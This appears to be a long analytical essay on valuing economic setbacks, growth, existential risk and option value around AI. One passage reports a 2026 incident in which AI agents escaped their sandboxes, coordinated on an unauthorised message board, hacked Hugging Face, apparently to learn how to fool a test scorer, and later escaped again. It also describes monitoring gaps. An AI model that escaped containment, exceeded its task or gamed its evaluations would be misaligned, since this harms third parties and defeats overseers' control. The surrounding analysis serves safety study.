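The lowest growth rate is a serious possibility. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, but Charles Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes only 0.3 percentage points of recent growth to forces that can continue in the long run. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a rising share of people in research and better use of talent. He allows that AI might raise growth, but notes that two centuries of automation have not done so and suggests that AI may only keep growth at 2% for a bit longer. If growth fell to 0.3%, an analyst who kept the discount rate at 4% would conclude that a permanent setback mattered less than before. One who used $c=2$ and no impatience would conclude that it mattered almost seven times as much, because future people would be little richer than we are,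 so losing a given amount of money would hurt them nearly as much as it would hurt us.

Someone who thinks that growth itself makes a setback worse therefore has to defend the claim that $c$ is below 1, which means that losing 1% of their income hurts people more as they get richer. That is possible, but it isn't obvious, and the fact that small differences in growth add up to large differences in income doesn't support it. They could instead argue that wealth brings something this measure of welfare leaves out, such as scientific discovery or a better chance of surviving the next disaster, but they would need separate evidence for that.

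Permanent losses are still large. Davidson uses logarithmic utility and a discount rate of only 0.2% a year, to allow for the chance that extinction or some other disruption prevents the benefits. At that rate, a permanent 5% loss is equivalent to losing 25 years of output, because it harms so many generations. If the gap closes at 2.4% a year, the loss falls to 1.9 years. For a patient person with ordinary views about wealth, how quickly the gap closes matters far more than economic growth.

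The welfare formula also understates severe losses. With $c$ at 2, halving everyone's income is twice as bad as the formula implies, and cutting it by 90% is ten times as bad as the formula implies. For the same reason, a 5% national loss does nearly twice as much immediate harm if it falls entirely on a tenth of the population, each losing half their income, as it does if everybody loses 5%. So a high value of $c$ gives less weight to a small loss in a rich future and more to a disaster that leaves people destitute now.

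### Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate

Even a one-off change in growth can be worth a great deal. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), the economist Matt Clancy imagines that slightly faster technological progress raises growth in American income per person from 2% to 2.1% for one year, before it returns to 2%. He values that one-year increase at about $1.2 trillion.

American output is about $90,000 a person, so an extra 0.1% is $90 each, or $30.6 billion for 340 million people. The gain continues after the year of faster growth ends, because later technology builds on a slightly better base. Clancy compares this to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, so Clancy counts 25 years of the extra $90, which comes to $765 billion for the whole population.

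The rest of the total comes from better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years each year for several decades. Growth of 2.1% is 5% faster than growth of 2%, so Clancy assumes that life expectancy also rises 5% faster that year. This adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life between $282,000 and $1.5 million. Clancy uses the lowest figure, which makes the extra 1.8 days worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion in total. With the highest figure, the health gain would be about $2.6 trillion.

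He acknowledges that the calculation ignores changes in population, keeps the gain at $90 a year although it would grow with incomes, leaves out everyone not yet born, and doesn't discount. Some of these simplifications raise the total and others lower it. Multiplying the first year's gain by 25 gives the same answer as the present-value formula when $r-g+k$ is 4%. With a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% and a permanent gain, the income part would be $1.5 trillion. If other people would soon have made the same discoveries, so that the gain faded at 10% a year, the income part would be $255 billion.

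Clancy also built a fuller model, which gives $1.2 trillion with its default settings. The online version, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), projects incomes and life expectancy over 300 years and calculates how much cash today would leave people equally well off without the extra progress. Clancy's guide to the tool, *What is progress worth?*, explains that it discounts future payments at a market interest rate, which users can change. Users exploring much faster growth should probably raise the interest rate too, for the reasons in the last table. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it seems, because both assume that the gain lasts.

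Applied to a slowdown, the estimate implies that a single year of growth at 1.9% would cost the United States about $1.2 trillion, some forty times the income lost in the first year. That is a fair estimate if the setback slows technological progress. If it only closes factories for a few weeks, engineers and doctors will know as much as they did before, and there is little reason to expect Americans to lose 1.8 days of life. Anyone using the figure to argue against a pause in AI development would therefore first have to show which technologies the pause would slow.

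The total is also made up of benefits too small for anyone to notice. The extra life adds up to about 1.7 million years, but each person gets less than two days. Clancy acknowledges that philosophers have long disagreed about adding up such small benefits. He thinks intuition misleads us here because we imagine what the gain would mean to one person and forget how many people would share it.

A large total benefit from research doesn't show that progress should come first, because other spending may do as much good. Davidson gives an example in which a donor spends an extra $20 billion on research, 1% of the world's annual total. This raises the incomes of 8 billion people by 0.01% for 50 years, which is equivalent to raising the incomes of 400 million people by 10% for one year. The donor could achieve the same benefit by giving $50 each to 400 million people who live on $500 a year. Davidson's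 more realistic estimate of the benefit of research is less than half as large, and it still leaves out possible harms, such as research that makes pandemics more likely. He is fairly sceptical that speeding up innovation should be society's top priority.

### Cowen's case for sustained growth

Tyler Cowen argues in his book *Stubborn Attachments* that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth, as long as they respect absolute human rights. He summarised the argument for an online symposium, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Most policies help some people and harm others, and it is hard to weigh the gains against the losses. But almost everyone would be better off in a much richer society, so Cowen thinks policies that lead to one mostly avoid this problem. He counts leisure and a sustainable environment as wealth, along with output.

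Compounding is central to the case. Cowen writes that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, the country would have been no richer than Mexico in 1990. Raising growth by two points makes income, after 55.5 years, three times what it would otherwise have been. But in both examples growth changes for decades. If a crisis lowers output by 5% once and doesn't affect later growth, output a century later is still 5% lower than it would have been. To apply Cowen's examples to an AI accident, one would have to show that the accident slowed growth for generations, for instance by leading governments to impose a lasting ban on a whole field of research.

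Cowen also refuses to discount future well-being merely because it is distant. People may be impatient for benefits in their own lives, he writes in his 2007 article, but people who haven't been born aren't waiting for theirs. Happiness also can't be invested to earn a return, as money can. He accepts that an extra dollar may mean less to richer people, but thinks we can account for that directly.

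On Cowen's view, $p$ is zero in the welfare formula, so with logarithmic utility a permanent loss of any size reduces total welfare by an infinite amount, whatever the rate of growth. If the gap closes at just 1% a year, a 5% setback is equivalent to losing five years of output. The result depends on how long the effect lasts, which Cowen calls the weakest point of his book. He fears that progress may revert to the mean, so that improvements are temporary and no policies can secure lasting ones. That would undermine his case for growth, but it would also make most setbacks less serious.

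He writes that a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable, and he doesn't claim that $c$ is below 1. His stronger reasons come from other values, since he thinks richer societies produce more creativity, have kinder workplaces and give people more chances to discover things. This is a reasonable way to avoid the problem of diminishing returns, but it changes what an analyst has to estimate. Income may triple in 55.5 years, but we can't infer from that how much more creative or kind the richer society would be.

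The sociologist Joshua Kim, who replied to Cowen in the same symposium, accepts that progressives underestimate compounding. But he asks why we should give up college spending and higher minimum wages now to make our grandchildren richer still, if they will be much richer than we are anyway. This is an argument for a $c$ above 1, and it is weaker if growth slows, because our grandchildren may then not be much richer.

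According to Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a summary of one of his talks, Cowen said his approach works best for people with modest time horizons in mind. On extremely long timescales, he said, existential risk far outweighs growth, a view Bostrom shares.

### Delay and the date of the end

All these calculations compare one growing path with another without considering whether the path ends. Ord shows how much this matters in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought. He imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year, including science, wealth and moral norms. Life would then be better in almost every future year, since people would always be a year further along. But humanity will end some day, and the benefit depends on whether the end would also come a year sooner.

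Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, works out both cases, and says that the same reasoning covers delays with the signs reversed. Let $v_0$ be the value of a year at today's level, $v_\tau$ the value of a year at the end of humanity's history, and $d$ the length of a short delay. During the delay, life stays as it is now. The change in the total value of the future is

$$-(v_\tau-v_0)\,d\ \text{ if the end date is fixed,}\qquad +v_0\,d\ \text{ if the end moves too}$$

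If the date of humanity's end is fixed, a delay replaces some time at the final, probably much better, level with the same amount of time at today's level. If the delay postpones the end by the same amount, humanity goes through the same history with some extra time at today's level. Suppose a year at the end would be worth ten of today's years. A one-year delay then loses the value of nine of today's years if the end date is fixed, and gains the value of one if the end date moves. Neither result depends on how long humanity lasts.

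The date of humanity's end might be fixed if the cause is the Sun burning out or an asteroid impact. It would move if the cause were something that progress brings closer, such as a weapon that anybody can build, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy. Ord thinks both kinds of ending are plausible, doesn't say which is likelier, and stresses that he isn't arguing against progress.

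Someone who can't tell which case applies can weight the two results by their probabilities. If the chance that the date is fixed is $q$, the expected loss from a one-year delay in the example is $9q-(1-q)$, or $10q-1$, measured in years at today's level. Delay is then harmful on average if $q$ is above 10%. If the final level were only twice as good as today's, $q$ would have to exceed 50%. So a person who expects the future to be vastly better than the present should usually regret delay, even if they think humanity will probably cause its own end.

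A setback is worse than a simple delay because people have to live through it. Imagine a collapse that takes 20 years to repair, during which the value of life averages 60% of today's level, and after which history continues as before. If the end date is fixed, the loss equals 188 of today's years. If the end date moves back 20 years too, the total rises by 12 of today's years, because 20 bad years have been added to an otherwise unchanged history. The people living at the time would still have much worse lives than they expected. On a person-affecting view, the fixed date is usually the better model, since a setback won't postpone most people's deaths.

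The effects of a permanent slow-down, by contrast, grow with the length of the future. Suppose humanity has a million years left, with the average year worth eight of today's and the final year worth ten. If the end date is fixed, slowing all progress by 1% for ever loses the equivalent of about 20,000 of today's years. If the slow-down also postpones the end in proportion, it instead adds about 80,000. But Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups, such as farming, only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. A setback that seems to slow progress permanently may likewise only delay it, if a later generation would repair the damage.

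The present-value formula hides all this because it sums over every future year without end. With a discount rate two percentage points above growth, the years after the first 500 also make up less than 0.01% of a permanent loss. Ord compares models that never end to a Ponzi scheme, in which each year takes benefits from the next and the debt never comes due. Discounting for impatience also hides the problem, because it gives the final years almost no weight. Ord finds it troubling that the case for faster progress might depend on ignoring the people who live at the end.

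Ord's simple version also leaves out risk during the delay. He notes that if advancing progress by a year meant skipping a year of today's dangers, it could be worthwhile even if every later danger also came sooner. A year's delay would then expose humanity to today's dangers for another year.

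## Counting what a setback does to later risks

If a war destroyed the technology that had made people safe, humanity would face today's dangers for longer, because later generations would have to develop it again. Other setbacks leave society with less to build on, so each later success adds less. Still others frighten people into fixing a fault that would otherwise have done far more damage. An expected value should include all these effects, but an analyst who estimates each one separately can easily count the same harm twice.

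### Facing the same dangers twice

William MacAskill imagines a case in which humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic then sets technology back by at least a century. The survivors' descendants eventually rebuild and have to develop superintelligence again, facing its dangers a second time. He calls this added danger Sisyphus risk, after the man in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill again every time it rolled down.

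Let $p$ be the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first attempt, and $q$ the chance of such a setback if humanity survives it. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

$$p+(1-p)\,q\,p$$

The second term is the chance that humanity survives the first attempt, suffers a setback and then fails on the second attempt. Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, or 17%. MacAskill uses a 10% chance of a setback as an illustration. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total risk to 18.4%.

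A rebuilt civilisation might suffer further setbacks. To allow for this, let $E$ be the chance that humanity eventually fails, however many attempts it makes. A setback sends humanity back to the start, where that chance is $E$ again, so

$$E=p+(1-p)\,q\,E,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,q}$$

The table applies both formulas to a 17% risk per attempt.

| Chance of a setback after each success | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with any number |
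|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 21.2% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% |

Unless setbacks are likely, the chance of several is too small to matter much. Both formulas assume that civilisation always rebuilds. If 5% of collapses were permanent, which is more than MacAskill expects, a single setback would add about 1.8 points instead of 1.4.

The effect on a particular danger can be much larger. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%, since some people would almost certainly survive one. But if there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a collapse after superintelligence arrives, and the second attempt at superintelligence carries a 10% risk, that adds 0.5%. Nuclear war's total contribution is then 0.6%, six times the direct figure. The same reasoning may not apply to climate change. A commenter on MacAskill's argument expected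 superintelligence to solve climate change, in which case any collapse climate change caused would probably come before the first attempt and wouldn't lead to a second.

On a person-affecting view, Sisyphus risk counts for almost nothing if rebuilding takes a century or more, because hardly anyone alive now would live to see the second attempt.

Reducing $p$ usually does more good than reducing $q$ by the same number of percentage points. Starting from 17% and 10%, a one-point cut in $p$ lowers the eventual risk by about 1.07 points, while a one-point cut in $q$ lowers it by only 0.17. A lower $p$ makes every attempt safer. A lower $q$ helps only if humanity survives the first attempt, and then it spares people a second attempt that they would probably have survived anyway. Differentiating $E$ shows that cutting $q$ does more only if

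$$p(1-p)>1-q$$

$q$ would have to be above about 91% if $p$ is 10%, and above 75% even if $p$ is 50%. But equal cuts may not be equally difficult, so a cheap way of preventing collapses could still be a better use of money than an expensive way of making AI slightly safer.

### How dangerous a second attempt would be

If the second attempt has a different risk, $p_2$, the possibility of one setback adds $(1-p)\,q\,p_2$ to the total risk. MacAskill suspects that $p_2$ is higher than $p$. He thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he says this is a low bar, and a rebuilt society would probably be closer to average. With a 5% risk now, a 20% risk next time and a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk is about 2 points, or two-fifths of the original risk. But $p_2$ could also be lower than $p$, because survivors who knew what had gone wrong might build more cautious institutions.

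They might also still know how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. MacAskill credits this objection to Davidson and replies that a collapse would probably destroy this knowledge, along with other rare skills and digital records. Several commenters were more hopeful. Copying a few gigabytes of research papers costs almost nothing, and the most important ideas might fit in a small book. A society close to building advanced AI would also have the equipment to read old drives and strong commercial reasons to try.

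One commenter added that the total knowledge survivors keep matters less than the balance between knowing how to build powerful AI and knowing how to control it. If they kept the methods for building it but lost those for controlling it, the second attempt could be more dangerous than the first. MacAskill suggests printing the main findings on paper or microfilm and storing them in several places. This would cost very little and would reduce $p_2$ rather than $q$.

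Surviving one attempt is also evidence that alignment isn't very hard. Suppose there is a 27% chance that alignment is hard, with a 50% risk at each attempt, and a 73% chance that it is easier, with a 5% risk. The average risk at the first attempt is 17%. Humanity is more likely to survive if alignment is easier, so after a success the chance that it is hard falls to 16%, and the risk at a second attempt falls to 12%. One setback then adds 1.0 percentage points of risk instead of 1.4. If alignment either always worked or always failed, a second attempt under the same conditions would add no risk.

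Aligned superintelligence might prevent the setback by helping to stop pandemics and wars. Machines don't catch diseases or need food, so a few surviving systems could also preserve most human expertise. MacAskill thinks this view is too optimistic about how soon protection would arrive. For decades, rival governments might each control powerful AI while the same technology made biological weapons cheaper. Sisyphus risk is proportional to $q$ when there is at most one setback, so if good protection cut $q$ from 10% to 1%, the added risk would fall to 0.14 percentage points.

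Smaller setbacks could matter too. A commenter argued that losing even ten years might make humanity repeat much of the dangerous period, and that such losses are more likely than a collapse. A 30% chance of a ten-year setback that repeated a third of the danger would add 1.4 points, as much as MacAskill's century-long collapse. Another participant agreed that a century isn't quite the right test, and suggested asking whether society falls back to a point before it had solved the problem.

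### Setbacks that make later disasters more likely

A setback can raise later risks without destroying any technology. Ord calls anything that increases existential risk an existential risk factor, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe by itself. He measures a factor by how much of the total risk would disappear without it. For example, he guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is 1.7 percentage points of the 17% total, far more than the 0.1% he gives for nuclear war directly. The difference comes from what a war, or the fear of one, might lead governments to do, such as developing new weapons or refusing to cooperate on AI.

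Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if the banking system keeps working and 7% if it collapses, because a poorer government would test its AI systems less carefully. If a collapse has a 10% chance, the overall risk is

$$(0.9\times5\%)+(0.1\times7\%)=5.2\%$$

A banking collapse adds 2 points to the risk if it has already happened, but the possibility of a future collapse adds only 0.2. An analyst who starts from a published estimate of 5.2% and then adds 0.2 points for banking collapses counts them twice, because the estimate already covers worlds with and without one. The same problem can arise with Sisyphus risk. MacAskill adds it to Ord's 17% because he understands Ord's estimates to focus mainly on direct, extinction-like outcomes. If Ord had already allowed for collapse followed by a second attempt, the addition would count this risk twice.

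The contributions of different risk factors can also overlap. If a catastrophe with a 2% chance requires both a war and a reckless AI project, preventing either one would remove the whole 2%, and preventing both would remove no more than that. Analysts can avoid double counting by listing the possible sequences of events, giving each a probability, and counting the catastrophe once in every sequence that ends in it.

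### Losses that multiply

Losses and gains in output multiply, so a country that loses 40% of its output has to grow by 67% to get it back. The physicist Ole Peters uses a simple gamble to show why this matters. A fair coin raises a player's wealth by 50% if it lands heads and cuts it by 40% if it lands tails. On average, each round produces a 5% gain, so after 20 rounds the mean wealth is $1.05^{20}$, or 2.65 times what the players started with. But a player with ten heads and ten tails ends up with

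$$(1.5\times0.6)^{10}=0.9^{10}\approx0.35$$

This is also the median, so a typical player loses almost two-thirds of their money. Only about a quarter of players finish ahead, and together they hold 91% of the total.

In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters argues that economists wrongly average across many players when each person lives through only one sequence of rounds. He thinks people should look at how fast their own wealth grows over time. In this gamble, a player's wealth shrinks over time by about 5% a round, although the average wealth across players grows by 5%.

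John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had worked out in 1956 how much to stake on bets like this. If a player stakes a share $f$ of their wealth each time, its long-run growth rate is

$$G(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f)$$

which is highest when $f$ is 25%. The table compares three stakes after 20 rounds.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
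| 25% (Kelly's rule) | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.65 | 0.35 |

Over enough rounds, a player who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who stakes any other fixed share. Peters's argument and Kelly's rule may therefore seem to show that expected value gives bad advice. The usual reply is that they show only that expected money does. For a person with logarithmic utility, the case where $c$ is 1 in the welfare formula, the expected change in utility from staking everything once is

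$$\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6\approx-0.05$$

So a person who maximises expected utility would refuse even one round at full stake and would stake 25% instead. If $c$ is 2, the best stake is about 12%. Someone who values every pound equally, such as a donor to a charity that could use any amount, would stake everything and accept probably losing most of it. In 1971 the economist Paul Samuelson similarly objected that not everyone wants to be almost certain of ending up richer than other players.

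This reply seems right to me in theory, but Peters's example is still a useful warning against averaging a country's possible incomes without asking how they would affect people's lives. An analyst who has already followed welfare through each possible sequence of gains and losses has counted the whole effect of volatility, and shouldn't subtract a further penalty for it.

People can also reduce the problem by sharing gains and losses. If three countries took Peters's gamble independently and divided their combined wealth equally after each round, they would typically grow by about 1.6% a round, whereas each alone would shrink by 5%. Sharing would help very little if they all lost together, as countries that relied on the same AI model might.

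The blogger Scott Alexander applies Kelly's rule to civilisation. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society has mostly recovered from the bad ones, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he argues that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good, and that building a technology that could destroy the world does this. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people might die in accidents while everyone else grew richer and safer. But humanity would have only a one in 1,024 chance of surviving ten technologies that each had an even chance of killing everyone.

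Ordinary expected value already includes that risk, since extinction ends every later gain, but it doesn't always favor caution. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of causing extinction and otherwise triples the value of the future. The expected value then rises by half with each attempt. After ten attempts it is 58 times as high, although humanity has almost certainly died out. This result depends on ten successes making the future 59,049 times as good as it was originally. If no future could be more than 100 times as good, the best policy would be to stop after four successes, but humanity would have only a one in 16 chance of getting that far.

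Logarithmic utility has the opposite problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction means a wealth of zero, people should refuse any technology with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it. Alexander doesn't go that far, since he accepts that the first vaccination carried a tiny risk of creating a deadly disease. A calculation therefore has to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, and Kelly's rule doesn't determine its size.

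Some of Alexander's readers also objected that refusing to build AI is itself a bet, because AI might prevent other disasters. Another pointed out that AI research consists of many projects, and that Kelly's rule would support starting small and raising the stakes after each success. That is sensible if early failures are limited and easy to see, but Alexander worries that a faulty AI might appear to work well until it is powerful enough to do enormous damage.

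### What a limited failure can teach

A limited failure can lower later risks if people learn from it. MacAskill doubts that they usually do, because he doesn't think the 1918 flu left the world better prepared for COVID-19. A commenter replied that without experience of earlier pandemics, scientists wouldn't have developed vaccines so quickly. People can also learn the wrong lesson. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that campaigners against nuclear power, alarmed by accidents such as Three Mile Island, made countries more dependent on fossil fuels and so did more harm than they prevented.

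The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is a recent test case. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had reduced safeguards and worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing systems, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to this test or a similar one.

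The direct harm was therefore small compared with what the agents had shown they could do. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others.

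The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for materials such as reference solutions. The difference matters because hiding the answers would help against agents that steal them, but not much against agents that try to deceive whoever marks their work.

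OpenAI had already missed a chance to learn from a smaller failure. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity crashed an internal software server in early July, the security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The people in charge of the repair didn't know about the board or understand what it meant, and the agents had created another by 8 July. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

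After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, isolated its sandboxes more strictly, and required that automatic monitors check the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, because agents stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved did much of the damage.

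These changes didn't prevent another escape. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours. In July, OpenAI's security team noticed nothing until eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If the allegations are accurate, detection had become much faster, but stopping the agents still depended on people.

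OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The tests probably taught OpenAI some of what another break-in would have, without harming another company.

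The best evidence that the lessons had lasted would be a falling rate of serious escapes per thousand hours that agents run, as the agents become more capable. The number of reported incidents is less useful because better monitoring finds more of them. California says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public, so outsiders couldn't have calculated the rate. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. The lessons would therefore have to last at its competitors too.

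Outsiders would also need to check the repairs. OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of the August investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found more weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations that would assess whether a developer's planned changes would reliably address the causes of the misbehaviour. Another test is whether OpenAI keeps its 30-minute rule when stopping a run would let a competitor get ahead.

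People disagree about how much we can infer from the break-in about larger dangers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in a major warning that might be the last. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame notes that the investigation didn't measure that risk.

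An incident can raise an analyst's estimate of a risk while reducing the risk itself. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of a much worse AI disaster at 5%. A break-in then reveals that agents are harder to control than anyone thought, and that the true figure was 8%. Laboratories respond with changes that reduce it to 6%. The analyst's estimate has risen by one percentage point, but the break-in has lowered the risk by two, because without it the risk would have stayed at 8%. Only the two-point reduction belongs in the calculation as an effect of the break-in.

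How long the changes last can matter more than how large they are at first. If new rules cut the yearly chance of a serious disaster by 0.2 percentage points and stay in force for 20 years, they remove about 4 points of risk in total. If half of the remaining benefit disappears every year, they remove only about 0.4. And if another incident would have led to the same rules a year later, the first one accounts for only about 0.2 points of the reduction, whether or not the rules last.

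## Valuing the ability to change course

OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in only after it had happened, but people can sometimes learn about a danger beforehand by putting off a decision. Delay is most useful when nobody could undo the decision later, and economists have a method for working out how much it is worth.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed a method for valuing the ability to change course in decisions about land. A planner who leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but can't make it wild again after flooding it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that if people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, the planner should be slower to develop it than a plain comparison of expected benefits suggests. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called it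 the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher's result holds even for people who don't mind risk, because it comes from the chance to use new information.

Economists now call this extra benefit of waiting "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn more. "Option value" is a broader term for the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. For example, an off switch on a system already in use has option value.

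### A choice in two periods

Suppose a government can deploy an AI system in its hospitals now or a year from now. If it deploys now, the system brings benefits of £10bn in the first year. In later years the system brings £30bn in total if it is safe, which has a probability of 80%, and costs £100bn if it is harmful. Once the hospitals depend on the system, nobody can remove it. In billions of pounds, deploying now is worth

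$$10+(0.8\times30)-(0.2\times100)=14$$

If researchers can find out within a year whether the system is safe, the government can wait and deploy it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 30 = 24. The government loses the first year's 10 but avoids an expected harm of 20.

If the government waits and learns nothing, it will deploy anyway, because the later benefits still outweigh the later harm on average. Waiting is then worth 24 − 20 = 4. The quasi-option value is 20, the difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it. A planner who forgot about learning would compare 14 with 4 and deploy immediately.

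Without any research the government would deploy now and get 14, so it should pay at most 10 for research that lets it get 24. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision. Listing the full quasi-option value of 20 as the benefit of a safety programme would count twice what the programme is worth.

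The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deploy everywhere now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the danger, and nobody can remove the system | 14 | 24 |
| Nobody learns anything | 14 | 4 |
| Research reveals the danger, and the government can remove the system | 34 | 24 |
| Only deployment reveals the danger | 14 | 4 |

Waiting is best only in the top row. If the government can remove a harmful system before it does damage, it should deploy now and collect the first year's benefits. If the government can discover the danger only by deploying the system, waiting achieves nothing.

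In that last case, though, the government can do better than either column by deploying the system in a tenth of its hospitals and observing the results. The trial brings benefits of 1 in the first year. If the system is safe, the government extends it everywhere and gains 30. If it is harmful, a tenth of the hospitals are stuck with it, a loss of 10. The trial has an expected value of 1 + 24 − 2 = 23, nearly as much as waiting for perfect research.

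That figure assumes a small trial would always expose a harmful system. If it does so only with probability $s$, and the government extends the system whenever the trial finds nothing, the trial is worth $5+18s$. This is better than immediate deployment only if $s$ is above one half. A trial in a tenth of hospitals would probably expose a system that often recommends the wrong dose, but it might miss a fault that does harm only when every hospital relies on the same system on the same day.

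Research is also imperfect, which limits how long it makes sense to wait. Suppose a year of research would expose a harmful system 80% of the time, and each year of waiting causes a loss of 10. The first year avoids an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, so waiting is worthwhile. If researchers find nothing, the probability of harm falls to about 5%. A second year would then avoid an expected harm of only about 4, which is less than the loss from waiting, so the government should deploy.

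### When learning argues against caution

Waiting to learn more can mean delaying a precaution. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that would cost a country £40bn. The government can build a defence now for £10bn, or build one later in a hurry for £20bn. If it will never learn more about the threat, it should build now, because £10bn is less than the expected loss of £12bn. But if its intelligence agencies will discover in time whether the attack is coming, it should wait, because a 30% chance of needing the £20bn defence has an expected cost of only £6bn.

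Here the chance to learn more favours leaving the country unprotected for a while, because the government can't recover the money if the attack never comes. The chance to learn generally favours the choice that is easier to change later, which in the hospital example was to hold back the AI.

In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether better information favours more or less early action. The test uses a graph of the later advantage of having acted early against the probability of harm. Better information favours less early action if the curve bends downwards, and more if it bends upwards.

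In the hospital example, early deployment makes no difference to the later years as long as the probability of harm is below 23%, since the government would deploy anyway. Above 23%, early deployment is a disadvantage that grows with the probability, so the graph bends downwards. Without research, the probability stays at 20% and the disadvantage is zero. Research would change the probability to either zero or 100%, making the average disadvantage 20, which is the quasi-option value.

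Many choices about AI are also about how much to use it rather than whether to use it. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a good whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much damage to expect. It finds that the prospect of better science justifies more prevention now only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people want to keep something in reserve.

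When $c$, the measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, is the same at every income, their condition holds only if $c$ is below 1. Learning has two opposing effects. It helps people adapt later, so they need less protection now, but it also makes their later circumstances depend on what they discover, so they want a larger reserve. If $c$ is 2, the first effect is larger, so people want less protection now. Irreversibility can still favour caution overall, and *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) examines when learning and irreversibility together support the precautionary principle. But expecting to know more next year is not enough on its own to justify a pause.

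### How fast a risky technology should spread

The hospital example has one decision and one date. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) extends the reasoning to a whole economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but people may discover that it has harmful uses in many sectors, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it can then switch back, and others can't. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

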